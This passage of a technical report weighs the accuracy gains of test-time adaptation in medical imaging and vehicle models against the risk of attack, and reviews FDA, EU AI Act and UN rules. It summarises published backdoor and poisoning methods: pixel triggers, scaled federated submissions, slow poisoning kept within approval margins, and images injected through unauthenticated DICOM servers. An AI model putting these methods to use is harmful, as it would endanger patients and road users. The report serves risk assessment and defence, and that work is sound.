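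| Step | Gain over live adaptation | What takes time | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The developer chooses the inputs and can limit how many come from one source | Waiting for enough cases from the new scanner or weather | Submit malicious inputs and hope the developer selects them |
| Labelling | Experts correct the model's confident mistakes | Expert hours, and sometimes a long wait for the true answer | Change labels, or alter images whose labels stay correct |
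| Retraining | The developer can mix old and new data, which limits forgetting | Hours to weeks of computing | Tamper with a downloaded starting model or the training software |
| Testing | People compare one fixed version with the old one | Assembling labelled cases for each scanner, patient group or type of weather | Use a trigger that the test cases lack |
| Staged release | A new fault affects only a few sites at first | Waiting for enough cases at those sites | Wait until every site has the new version |
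| Monitoring | Sites run identical weights and can pool their results | Confirming the true answers | Keep the errors rare |
| Rollback | Operators restore a version they know | Very little, if they stored it | Exploit faults that the update had corrected |

Labelling is often the slowest step. The cardiologist in Ugurlu and colleagues' study outlined 1,373 heart examinations. At an assumed 20 minutes each, that is more than 11 weeks of full-time work. Some labels also take years to obtain. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) describes a blood test for cancer whose results researchers were checking against doctors' diagnoses over the following 30 months. The test result may also change what doctors and patients do, which makes the correct label even harder to establish.

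A staged release limits the harm from a fault but may not reveal it. Suppose a new version makes a dangerous error on one scan in 1,000. It has a 61% chance of making no such error in its first 500 scans. The first sites would need to process about 3,000 scans to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one, and someone would still have to recognise it.

Common faults also take time to confirm. ContaCT, one of Feng and colleagues' examples, looks for blocked arteries in CT scans of the brain and alerts a specialist. It detected 87% of blockages in its original evaluation. If an update lowered that to 82%, a standard statistical test would need about 310 patients with confirmed blockages to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A hospital with five such patients a week would need more than a year to reach that number, but twenty such hospitals running the same version could pool their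 results and reach it in about three weeks. Hospitals whose models had adapted differently could not pool their results so easily.

Developers normally attach a digital signature to an update, so a hospital or car can reject a file that someone else made or altered. The signature gives no protection if the developer trained the update on poisoned data.

### Poisoned training data in medical imaging

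An attacker who can add or change training images can create a backdoor. The model learns to give a chosen answer when an image contains a small mark, called the trigger, and otherwise behaves normally. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2020) did this to a chest X-ray classifier with a 3 × 3 pixel trigger. On images with the trigger, the attack reached an AUC of up to 1.00. On clean images, the model still reached an AUC of up to 0.85, so a developer who tested only clean images could easily have approved it.

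Independent labelling stops the simplest version of this attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger to an image of a diseased lung and labels it healthy. A radiologist who rereads the image would notice the wrong label. Independent labelling helps less if the attacker adds the trigger only to images of healthy lungs. All the labels are then correct, but the model may still learn to associate the trigger with healthy lungs and later classify diseased lungs as healthy when the trigger is present.

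Rolling back to the previous weights removes the backdoor from the hospitals' models, but the malicious images remain in the developer's collection. Unless someone finds and deletes them, the next version may learn the same backdoor. The developer therefore needs to keep a copy of the old model and a record of where each image came from and which model versions were trained on it.

An attacker who targets reviewed updates has to wait longer and get past more checks than one who targets live adaptation. However, a successful attack could affect every hospital that installs the update, whereas poisoning one hospital's adapting copy would affect only that hospital.

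### Malicious participants in joint training

Hospitals that can't share scans can still train a model together through federated learning, in which they share only weight changes. The developer can freeze the combined model and test it before release, so federated learning is compatible with reviewed updates. But the steps before the freeze are harder to check, because the developer never sees the images or labels.

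Simple averaging gives one participant a lot of power. If ten hospitals take part and the nine honest ones propose no change to a certain weight, an attacker at the tenth can raise it by 0.1 by submitting a change of 1.0. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) used this kind of scaling in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. An attacker selected for a single round could immediately bring the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. Their tests used photographs and text, so the figure may not apply to medical scans.

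The server can limit the size of each submission. With a limit of 0.1, the attacker in this example could move the average by only 0.01 per round and would need at least ten rounds. The limit can also slow honest learning, particularly from a hospital whose updates are large because its patients or scanners differ most from the others. Some systems encrypt the individual submissions so that the server can read only their sum, which protects patients' privacy but makes a malicious submission harder to find.

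*FedPoisonTTP*'s results on shared live adaptation are a poor guide to this risk, because half of its participants were malicious and nobody tested the combined model before using it. Reviewers would probably have noticed the large, general drop in accuracy that those attacks caused, but they would be much less likely to find a backdoor.

### Bio-creep

A model can also get worse without an attacker, through a series of updates that each look acceptable. Researchers call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where it can occur when each new drug only has to be almost as good as the one before.

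Feng and colleagues studied rules for approving updates automatically. They call a new version acceptable if, for a permitted loss ε,

new score ≥ old score − ε on every measure, and new score > old score on at least one.

The permitted loss is useful because a developer may reasonably accept slightly lower sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the model detects) for much higher specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). But the rule can approve two changes in a row that together make both measures worse. Here is a made-up example that starts from ContaCT's original figures and uses an ε of 5 percentage points:

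| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Compared with the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 89% | (original) |
| 2 | 83% | 90% | Acceptable: sensitivity down 4 points, specificity up 1 |
| 3 | 84% | 86% | Acceptable: specificity down 4 points, sensitivity up 1 |

Version 3 is three points worse than version 1 on both measures. Reviewers who compared it directly with version 1 would have rejected it.

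In their first simulation, Feng and colleagues imagined a manufacturer whose proposals gradually deteriorate, perhaps because it wants a simpler or cheaper product. Each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. They simulated 200 rounds of proposals and repeated this 50 times. These are the averages:

| Approval rule | Updates approved | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
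|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Compare with the latest version only | 8.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Compare with the original version only | 1.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Compare with every approved version, with an error budget | 1.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |

Comparing with only the latest version lowered each measure by about seven points. The last rule, aACP-BAC, prevented nearly all of this loss. It also has an error budget, because someone who runs enough tests will eventually approve a bad update by chance. The budget limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. If a developer spread that evenly over 15 tests, each would have at most about a 1.3% chance of wrongly approving an update, compared with 5% under the simpler rules.

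Comparing proposed updates with only the original version worked in that simulation but failed in another, where the original was weak, scoring 69.7% on both measures. The proposals in the second simulation first improved, then alternately declined and improved. Almost all of them beat the original, so the rule approved about 42 updates and ended at 74.9%. The rule with the error budget approved about two and ended at 79.9%.

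Careful approval also delays good updates. In a simulation where a model trained on increasing amounts of data, approving every update immediately and using the error budget both led to a final sensitivity of about 95%. Averaged over the whole period, sensitivity was 92.2% with immediate approval and 82.5% with the budget, compared with 57.4% for a model that never changed. The budget therefore kept most of the benefit of updating, but patients would have received less accurate results while updates were delayed.

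The most worrying result for a hospital with changing scanners or patients came from a simulation in which shifting conditions kept changing which of two versions was better. The proposed updates were worse on average but looked better at certain times. The rule with the error budget ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for a model that never changed. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), explains that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data comes from the same distribution throughout. This limitation matters in practice because distribution shift is the usual reason for updating a model. The paper looks for approval rules that tolerate such shifts.

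These results come from simulations of accuracy scores and simple classifiers, so they show that bio-creep can happen but not how common it is in real devices. An attacker could also exploit it by poisoning a little of the data for each version and keeping each drop in performance within the permitted margin. Feng and colleagues suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. That review would be a good time to compare the current version with all its predecessors on the same recent cases.

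### FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A significant change usually requires a new submission. Under a predetermined change control plan, FDA reviews certain future changes along with the device. The manufacturer can then make them without a new marketing application, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024).

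FDA published its final guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarises the three parts of a plan as the modifications, the methods and an assessment of their impact. For a model that outlines tumours, the manufacturer might list retraining on scans from two more makes of scanner as a modification. Under methods, it would specify how it will collect and label the scans and how it will retrain, test and release the model, including the scores that the new version must reach. In the impact assessment, it would weigh the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The requirement to assess the changes together gives FDA a chance to ask about bio-creep.

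Changes must keep the device within its intended use, so a manufacturer could not use this plan to turn a model that outlines tumours into one that recommends treatment. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that FDA's guidance is not legally enforceable, so a manufacturer may propose another approach. Once FDA has authorised a plan, however, only changes that follow it are exempt from further review.

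FDA does not exclude devices that keep learning. A manufacturer can propose changes that the software will make automatically, and changes that differ between hospitals, but it would still have to say in advance what may change and how it will verify the result. Verification is difficult for test-time adaptation because the new scans have no labels. The software could test itself on a fixed set of labelled scans after every update and undo the update if its score fell. This test would detect model collapse, but it might miss a targeted attack or a problem that occurs only with the new scanner.

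Caption Guidance is an early example of an imaging device with a change control plan for future modifications. The software helps people without specialist training position an ultrasound probe correctly to image the heart. FDA authorised it in February 2020 and drew attention to the manufacturer's use of the plan in its 2021 action plan for AI software.

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that 10.2% of new clearances for AI devices in 2025 included an authorised plan. Its *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026) counts 1,614 devices on FDA's AI list in September 2026, but the 10.2% can't be applied to that total because many of those devices are older than the guidance. According to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, Dabek and colleagues studied devices from 2023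 to 2025 and also found that most manufacturers did not use plans, which the researchers considered a missed opportunity. One reason may be that a manufacturer has to predict its changes precisely enough for FDA to review them.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates continued learning more explicitly. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Most diagnostic imaging software is in this group. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

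If a system continues to learn after release, Article 15 requires its developer to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. The article also requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, other attacks on the training data, and attacks that use deceptive inputs.

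It is less clear whether the poisoning duty covers the images that a model receives in use. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. Tent uses incoming images to adjust the model's scales and shifts, so those images seem to meet the definition. A method that only replaces the normalisation statistics adjusts no learned parameters, so its developer could argue that the incoming images are not training data. However, Wu and colleagues' attack works mainly through those statistics. The duty to protect against deceptive inputs might still apply.

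Under Article 43, a change to a system that continues to learn does not require a new assessment if the developer specified the change before the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This rule resembles FDA's plan. A developer could perhaps satisfy Article 43 by setting a minimum accuracy and limits on which weights may change and by how much. Limits on the weights alone would not be enough, because P²-TTA's small permitted steps could add up to a large change during a long drive.

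The Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to cars, which have separate approval rules, but the EU must take many of the same requirements into account when it writes future vehicle legislation.

### UN rules on vehicle security and software

Many countries, including the EU's members and Japan, approve each type of vehicle before sale under United Nations regulations. Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer has to identify cyber risks, test its protections and monitor attacks throughout a vehicle type's life. The regulation's list of threats includes forged messages, tampered updates and manipulated sensor readings, but not specifically the poisoning of a model that learns in use. Testing for poisoning therefore depends on whether the manufacturer or the approval authority recognises it as a risk.

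*UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) covers vehicles that permit software updates. Manufacturers must identify which software versions affect an approved function, check whether an update changes that function, and protect the update from tampering. If the update affects the approval, they must go back to the approval authority. The vehicle must also be able to restore the previous version, or enter a safe state, if an update fails or stops partway. That requirement does not cover an update that installs correctly but makes the model worse, so the manufacturer needs its own criteria for a rollback.

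The vehicle industry has generally accepted that AI in vehicles should not keep learning in use without review. The carmakers' association OICA agreed that a new version of AI software relevant to a vehicle's approval needs approval under Regulation 156. It did so at a UN meeting that discussed *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum. OICA and the parts suppliers' association later submitted *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023). An expert from the UN's telecommunications agency praised it for describing the good practice of building, testing and freezing software before deployment.

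The forum adopted a similar principle in June 2024. According to UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), updates from AI functions shall not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. A more recent paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, is stricter. It describes retraining as always producing a new version, which developers must validate and assess again, and it rules out incremental training in the field for regulated safety systems.

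These papers are guidance and statements of practice, so they aren't a binding ban. They also don't settle whether replacing normalisation statistics counts as training. The authorities may struggle to judge such questions. UNECE's *AI*, a proposal to set up a working group, warns that authorities have no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI for safety-critical functions. The group now working on this plans to submit a reference document in June 2027, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

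### New rules for automated driving

In June 2026 the forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

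According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring on the road. This suits software that changes often, because the manufacturer must keep monitoring the system after approval. But it also leaves more to the judgement of authorities with little experience in auditing AI.

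The rules defer important questions about changes after approval to a second phase. GlobalAutoRegs lists "software parameter adaptation", "system updates and thresholds" and end-to-end AI among the topics for that phase. The first could include the kinds of adjustment that P²-TTA makes, or it might mean something much simpler, such as settings for a particular vehicle. The working group holds its first meeting on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments.

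To speed up reviewed updates, the Netherlands has proposed that authorities assess how a manufacturer manages its data, development, testing and monitoring, so that they don't have to approve each model update again. This would bring the UN system closer to FDA's plans, but FDA authorises particular changes and the tests for them, while the Dutch proposal would rely more on the manufacturer's general competence. A competent manufacturer can still release a version with a backdoor if its test images lack the trigger.

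The United States does not approve vehicles by type. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, can investigate or require a recall if it finds a defect. Manufacturers can therefore usually update driving software without asking NHTSA first. This makes reviewed updates faster than under the UN system, but the manufacturer does the review itself.

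NHTSA has more control over vehicles that need an exemption from a safety standard, for example because they have no steering wheel. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that conditions fixed for a vehicle's whole life don't suit technology that keeps improving. The agency now attaches an "operational authorization" based on what the system can do at the start, and it can change that authorization later. A company might begin with a small, low-speed service and then ask to expand it. The notice describes how NHTSA controls where and how the vehicles operate, but it doesn't set out a test for each new set of weights.

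NHTSA also plans new voluntary guidance on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists continuous safety monitoring and improvements after deployment among the possible topics. The comment period runs until July 2027. The US government also helped write the UN's parallel global technical regulation. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), countries that have signed the relevant agreement are expected to consider adopting some or all of it. The United States can decline if it gives its reasons.

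### What each sector allows

| Sector and rules | Changes possible without a new approval | Security of the adaptation process |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, US | Minor changes, and changes that follow an authorised plan | General cybersecurity duties; FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices mentions data poisoning |
| Medical devices, EU AI Act (from August 2028) | Changes that the developer specified before the first assessment | Developers must address feedback loops and, where appropriate, data poisoning |
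| Vehicles, UN rules | Updates that don't affect an approved function | Manufacturers test for the cyber risks they identify; no specific duty on poisoning |
| Vehicles, US | Most software changes, if the vehicle still meets federal standards | No specific duty on poisoning |

Medical regulators have gone further than vehicle regulators in letting manufacturers agree on changes with them in advance. FDA's predetermined change control plans and the AI Act could both, in principle, permit a model that adapts by itself within tested limits. The UN vehicle rules are more flexible about updates that don't affect approved functions, but a change to how a car perceives the road or plans its path would probably affect one.

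None of these rules specifically requires the most important test for live adaptation, in which an attacker submits inputs to the adapting model and an assessor measures the effect on other users. The AI Act comes closest because it mentions both continued learning and poisoning, but it leaves the choice of test to developers and technical standards. A manufacturer could therefore thoroughly test the security of the software that delivers its updates and never test whether a malicious scan or camera image can change the model after installation.

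## Weighing accuracy against attack in a hospital and in a vehicle

Test-time adaptation adds the most risk when an attacker can submit inputs to a shared model but can't reach the victim's own input. Someone who can alter a patient's scan, or put a false object in front of a car, can often cause a wrong answer even if the model is frozen. Researchers have demonstrated many such direct attacks on medical and driving systems, but none of those described here targeted an adapting model. Park and colleagues came closest, with an attack on a segmentation model that was adapting to computer-generated street scenes. Medical imaging seems to have no equivalent, although little-known tests may exist.

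### Ways into a hospital's model

| Route | Who could use it | Results at risk with a frozen model | Results also at risk with continual adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled cloud service | Any customer, or someone who takes over a customer's account | The attacker's own | Other customers' |
| One scanner's queue | Staff, or someone who hides a device on the scanner's connection | Scans that the attacker alters | Later scans that the attacker never touches |
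| A patient's own scan | The patient | That patient's | Later patients' |
| Stored images | An intruder in the image archive | Patients whose images the intruder alters or adds | Later patients', if the archive forwards images to the model |
| Control of the software | An insider or a supplier | Everyone's | None, because the insider could simply replace the model |

The pooled cloud service is the closest match to the published poisoning attacks. Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker can't see anyone else's images and doesn't know which adaptation method the service uses, but still succeeded about 90% of the time on damaged photographs. The attack requires the victim's image to be in the same batch and carry the trigger. In a hospital, the attacker would need to get that trigger into the scan, perhaps as a small object on the patient's skin.

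An attacker on a scanner's own connection can alter scans more directly. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, secretly connected a device to a CT scanner in a working hospital, then intercepted and altered its scans. Their software cuts a small block out of a scan, uses a generative network to redraw it with or without a lung tumour, and pastes it back. Three radiologists read 70 altered scans and 30 genuine ones. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with an added tumour and declared 94% of those with a removed tumour healthy. After being told about the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the first group and 87% of the second. An AI screening model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been altered.

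An attacker with this much access has little reason to poison an adapting model. The main advantage of poisoning would be that the damage could continue after the attacker removed the device, and nobody would find anything wrong with the victim's scan. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) recommends attaching a cryptographic signature to each image at capture, a standard protection against tampering. A signature would expose a redrawn tumour but not poisoning, because a poisoning victim's image is genuine. Signatures would make it harder to slip forged images into the stream, but a malicious customer with a real scanner could still submit signed ones.

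Hospital staff can't be expected to catch forged images by eye. In the study RSNA describes, 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half of them AI-generated. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed the fakes made with ChatGPT before anyone mentioned them. Once they knew, they told real from fake correctly 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Image archives are often easier to reach than scanners. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, searched the internet for services that use DICOM, the standard protocol for exchanging medical images. After excluding decoys and other false positives, they found 3,979 that accepted connections without authentication. None used encryption, and 1,551 had known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. About half showed no sign of maintenance over five months.

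DICOM includes a command for storing images, so an outsider may be able to add false scans to a server that doesn't check permissions. Yaben and colleagues did not try this, for ethical reasons, and their count doesn't show how many of the servers would accept a false scan or pass it to an AI model. But if an archive automatically forwards every new scan to an adapting model, an outsider could poison that model even if the hospital believes it is private.

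Patients may also have reasons to alter their own scans. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* warns that someone could turn a normal chest X-ray into one that appears to show disease, for example to claim insurance. One altered X-ray would rarely affect other patients, even if the model adapts continually. But a CT scan can contain hundreds of slices, so one patient can fill a whole batch if the model treats each slice as a separate input.

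*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) argues that a model can resist small changes to pixels and still misread an altered image that looks like an ordinary scan. Tests that look only for small pixel changes may therefore miss these forgeries, and a filter for abnormal inputs would probably let them through. However, they might poison the model only weakly, since an ordinary-looking image should disturb the normalisation statistics less than an extreme one.

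The insider in Wu and colleagues' study can read other users' images but can't change them, which plausibly describes an employee who monitors a service. An insider with broader permissions could alter the results directly and would choose poisoning mainly because it is harder to trace.

### Ways into a vehicle's model

Anyone can put an object beside a road, but one misread image doesn't necessarily fool a car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign therefore has to succeed whenever the system might detect it. This memory presumably helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign, because one detection could be enough.

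*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) showed that flat mirrors, without any electronics, can redirect a lidar's beams to create phantom obstacles or hide real ones. The paper tested the effect in real-world experiments and on Autoware, an open-source driving system, where the false readings triggered hazardous driving.

Poisoning a car's model with objects placed in the scene would be harder than fooling it once. The published poisoning attacks calculate the value of every pixel, but someone who puts up posters can't control exactly how they look to a moving camera. The camera would also have to capture the posters often enough to shift the model's statistics or weights. A car waiting in traffic would be an easier target because the same objects stay in view for much longer.

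An attacker can also interfere with the sensors. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) simulated three attacks on the cameras of two driving agents. Sound disturbed the image stabiliser and blurred the picture, electromagnetic interference added coloured strips, and digital alterations created ghost objects. Driving scores fell by as much as 99%, and even intermittent attacks caused catastrophic failures.

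These results come from one simulated route of 1,130 metres. Because the driving score depends partly on the distance completed, a car that stops for good also scores close to zero. *SoK* (2025), which traces sensor attacks through to their consequences, shows that hiding an object from lidar leads to a collision only if the car relies mainly on lidar when it combines data from its sensors and the attacker keeps up the interference at close range.

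Interference might do more lasting damage to a car whose model adapts. The model could adapt to blurred or striped frames as if they were new driving conditions, and keep the worse weights after the interference stops. Cong and colleagues' result with very noisy images makes this plausible, but it comes from photographs of single objects. Sahu and colleagues also built a detector that checks whether three overlapping cameras and two successive frames agree. An operator could use a detector like this to pause adaptation, although theirs was trained on three particular attacks and might miss others.

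Some vehicles share sensor data to warn each other about things out of sight. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack that changes the reported positions of objects in real time while avoiding anomaly detectors. The attacker predicts how the victim vehicle will react and times the false reports to cause unsafe driving. This works on a frozen model because the false data directly alters what the vehicle perceives on the road.

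If a fleet pooled the weight changes from live adaptation, one car could affect the others from any distance. *FedPoisonTTP* is the closest test of this, but it used photographs, and half of the participants were malicious. A fleet that only collects data for reviewed updates is also exposed to poisoning, but staff can select and test the data first.

There is also less research on vehicles than the number of papers on adversarial attacks suggests. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, reviews 237 papers, of which only 79 are specifically about autonomous systems. It sorts threats into those that affect data, training and inference (when the model is in use). Poisoning an adapting model would fall under both training and inference, so a security team that assigns each stage to different people could easily overlook it.

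### The break-even share of time under attack

An operator can compare the benefit of adaptation on ordinary days with the harm during attacks. Let F be the frozen model's error rate, A the adapting model's error rate without an attack, K its error rate during an attack, and p the share of time under attack. The adapting model's average error rate is

(1 − p) × A + p × K.

The frozen model's error rate stays at F, so the two are equal when

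p* = (F − A) / (K − A).

Adaptation gives fewer errors on average if attacks occur less than this share of the time. The formula applies only if A is below F and K is above F. If K is also below F, adaptation is better even under constant attack. If A is above F, adaptation is worse even without an attack.

For Tent on CIFAR-10-C, Su and colleagues' figures give (43.8 − 19.7) / (73.9 − 19.7), or about 44%. The same calculation gives very different answers for other methods and benchmarks:

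| Benchmark and method | Arrangement of malicious batches | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, Tent | Evenly spread | 44% |
| CIFAR-10-C, EATA | Evenly spread | 95% |
| CIFAR-10-C, EATA | Concentrated | 78% |
| CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA | Either | None: always better than frozen |
| CIFAR-100-C, Tent | Either | None: always worse than frozen |
| CIFAR-100-C, EATA | Evenly spread | 93% |
| CIFAR-100-C, SAR | Evenly spread | 60% |

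CoTTA outperformed the frozen model under every attack in this study, on all three benchmarks. This result depends on the set-up, since CoTTA was slightly worse than the frozen model in Hoang and colleagues' tests even without an attack.

A model can have a high break-even share and still be unsafe. EATA's is 95% because the strongest evenly spread attack made it only slightly worse than the frozen model, but both were wrong about 45% of the time under that attack. The share also depends on how many inputs the attacker controls. These figures assume the attacker controls half of all inputs during an attack. If the attacker controls a fifth, Tent's break-even share on CIFAR-10-C rises to about 56%, and at a tenth, Tent stays better than the frozen model throughout.

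K is also only the worst result measured so far. In Su and colleagues' tests, ROID always beats the frozen model, so it has no break-even share. But under Hoang and colleagues' simpler attack, which resubmits misclassified images, its break-even share on CIFAR-100-C is 57%.

The time under attack has to include recovery. In Cong and colleagues' experiment with test-time training, recovery took more than five times as many images as the attack itself.

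Many of the attacks on scans and sensors also harm a frozen model, and then only the additional harm counts against adaptation. If the frozen model's error rate under the same attack is G, the formula becomes

p* = (F − A) / [(F − A) + (K − G)].

If electromagnetic interference leaves both models equally useless, K equals G and the break-even share is 100%, so this attack gives no reason to prefer the frozen model. An operator who includes every possible attack in the first formula will therefore overestimate how much adapting weakens security.

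### Why average error misleads

The break-even share treats all errors as equally harmful, but a targeted attacker chooses the error that matters most. A second calculation can give that error a higher cost:

break-even attack probability per batch = ordinary errors avoided per batch / (attack success rate × cost of one targeted error).

In Su and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, Tent reduced the error rate by 24 percentage points, or about 48 fewer errors in a batch of 200 images. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the targeted attack on Tent succeeded 84% of the time when 40 of the 200 images were malicious. If one targeted error does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary ones, Tent's benefit equals the expected harm when the probability of an attack on a batch is 48 / (0.84 × 1,000), or about 6%.

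| Assumed cost of one targeted error, in ordinary errors | Break-even attack probability per batch |
|---|---|
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |

These figures are illustrative. The two studies used different networks and different levels of image damage, and the calculation leaves out any ordinary errors that the attack also causes. Wu and colleagues' own results on ImageNet-C avoid the mismatch between studies. Adaptation there prevented at least 24 errors per batch, and the attack on Tent succeeded 99% of the time with ten malicious images. If a successful attack does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary errors, the break-even probability is about 2.4%.

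The assumed harm of an error caused by an attacker, relative to an ordinary error, matters more than anything the studies measured, and benchmarks don't measure it. For a model that looks for tumours, the two may be equally harmful, because a patient can suffer as much from an ordinary missed tumour as from one that an attacker arranged. The ratio could be enormous for a model that sorts holiday photographs, since its ordinary errors do almost no harm.

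Adaptation may be justified even when an attack would do serious harm. If an attacker strikes one batch in 10,000, the expected harm is equivalent to 0.084 ordinary errors per batch, while adaptation avoids 48. An operator who trusts that probability should adapt, but it is harder to judge whether the probability deserves any trust.

### Whether to rely on the odds of an attack

The case for accepting the risk of adapting a model is strongest where distribution shift is common and attackers have little access. New scanners and foggy mornings are routine, and a frozen model that is badly matched to them makes errors every day. Unintended errors can harm patients as much as deliberate ones. An operator who refuses to adapt the model because an attack is remotely possible is choosing to accept these errors, and needs to justify that choice too.

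However, an attacker can choose the target and the timing, whereas fog occurs by chance. Suppose a model reads 12,500 scans a year and an attacker strikes once, aiming at a particular politician. The average rate is one attack in 12,500 scans, but that figure is almost useless for estimating the politician's risk. An attacker could also wait for badly degraded images, where Wu and colleagues' attack succeeded more often and the operator most needs adaptation. The rate of attacks may also rise as more systems adapt, because attackers would have more to gain from learning how to poison them.

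Past attacks are also a poor guide because they are hard to count. Yaben and colleagues ran a decoy image server for 324 days. Its raw logs overstated activity by up to 83% because they recorded unrelated internet traffic as medical-image sessions. But most visitors who tested the connection went no further, perhaps because the more capable ones recognised the decoy. A hospital that counts attacks on its own systems could therefore count too many or too few.

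One alternative is to compare worst cases and ignore how likely they are. This doesn't automatically favour a frozen model. In Su and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA's worst error rate was about 21%, while the frozen model's was always about 44%. Tent's worst error rate, however, was 75%. But this comparison considers only known attacks, and ROID shows how quickly a new one can change the result.

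A reasonable compromise is to estimate from data how often shift occurs, but to assess attackers by their access. The operator would ask who could submit inputs, how many they could submit, and what they could achieve. The probability of an attack then matters only for attackers the system can't keep out.

### How standards and practitioners treat the choice

Established standards also distinguish accidents from attacks. ISO 14971, the main risk-management standard for medical devices, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In its guidance on medical-device cybersecurity, FDA considers past data unreliable for predicting attacks and asks manufacturers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. For an adapting model, the manufacturer would have to consider whether outsiders can get images into a shared batch, even if no such attack were known.

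Road vehicles have separate standards for faults and attacks. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronic systems and rates a hazard by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and whether people could still avoid that harm. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity and rates how feasible an attack is. One of its methods considers the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and window of opportunity that the attacker needs. By those criteria, Su and colleagues' attack requires a lot of expertise, while Hoang and colleagues' requires almost none but needs a very long window.

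Some developers also publish their approach to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600 is a standard for autonomous vehicle safety cases. The self-driving truck company Aurora has published a framework that includes, among its main claims, that its vehicles improve continuously and are resilient to misuse. These claims are easier to support for a fixed model, because the tested model is the one on the road. For an adapting model, the developer would have to argue that every state the model could reach is safe, or that something reliably stops it from reaching unsafe ones.

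Interviews suggest that many organisations weren't ready to assess such attacks. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Data poisoning was the attack that worried them most often. The interviews took place before Wu and colleagues published their attack, so they don't directly cover test-time adaptation. Direct evidence of how hospitals or carmakers have made this choice seems scarce.

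### A hospital with a new slide scanner

Suppose a hospital laboratory buys a new slide scanner and uses a model to decide whether each slide contains a tumour. The laboratory reads 50 slides a day for 250 days a year and runs the model on its own server. The error rates below for the frozen and continually adapting models are Nielen and colleagues' averages for one network on lymph-node images, with ROID as the adaptation method. The other figures are assumptions, including the six-month wait for a reviewed update. During that wait, the laboratory averages the frozen model's predictions over several views.

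| Option | Error rate | Errors in year 1 | Errors in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 12.6% | 1,575 | 1,575 |
| Frozen model, several views | 12% (assumed) | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Single-case adaptation | 11% (assumed) | 1,375 | 1,375 |
| Continual adaptation | 5.2% | 650 | 650 |
| Reviewed update after six months | 12%, then 4% (assumed) | 1,000 | 500 |

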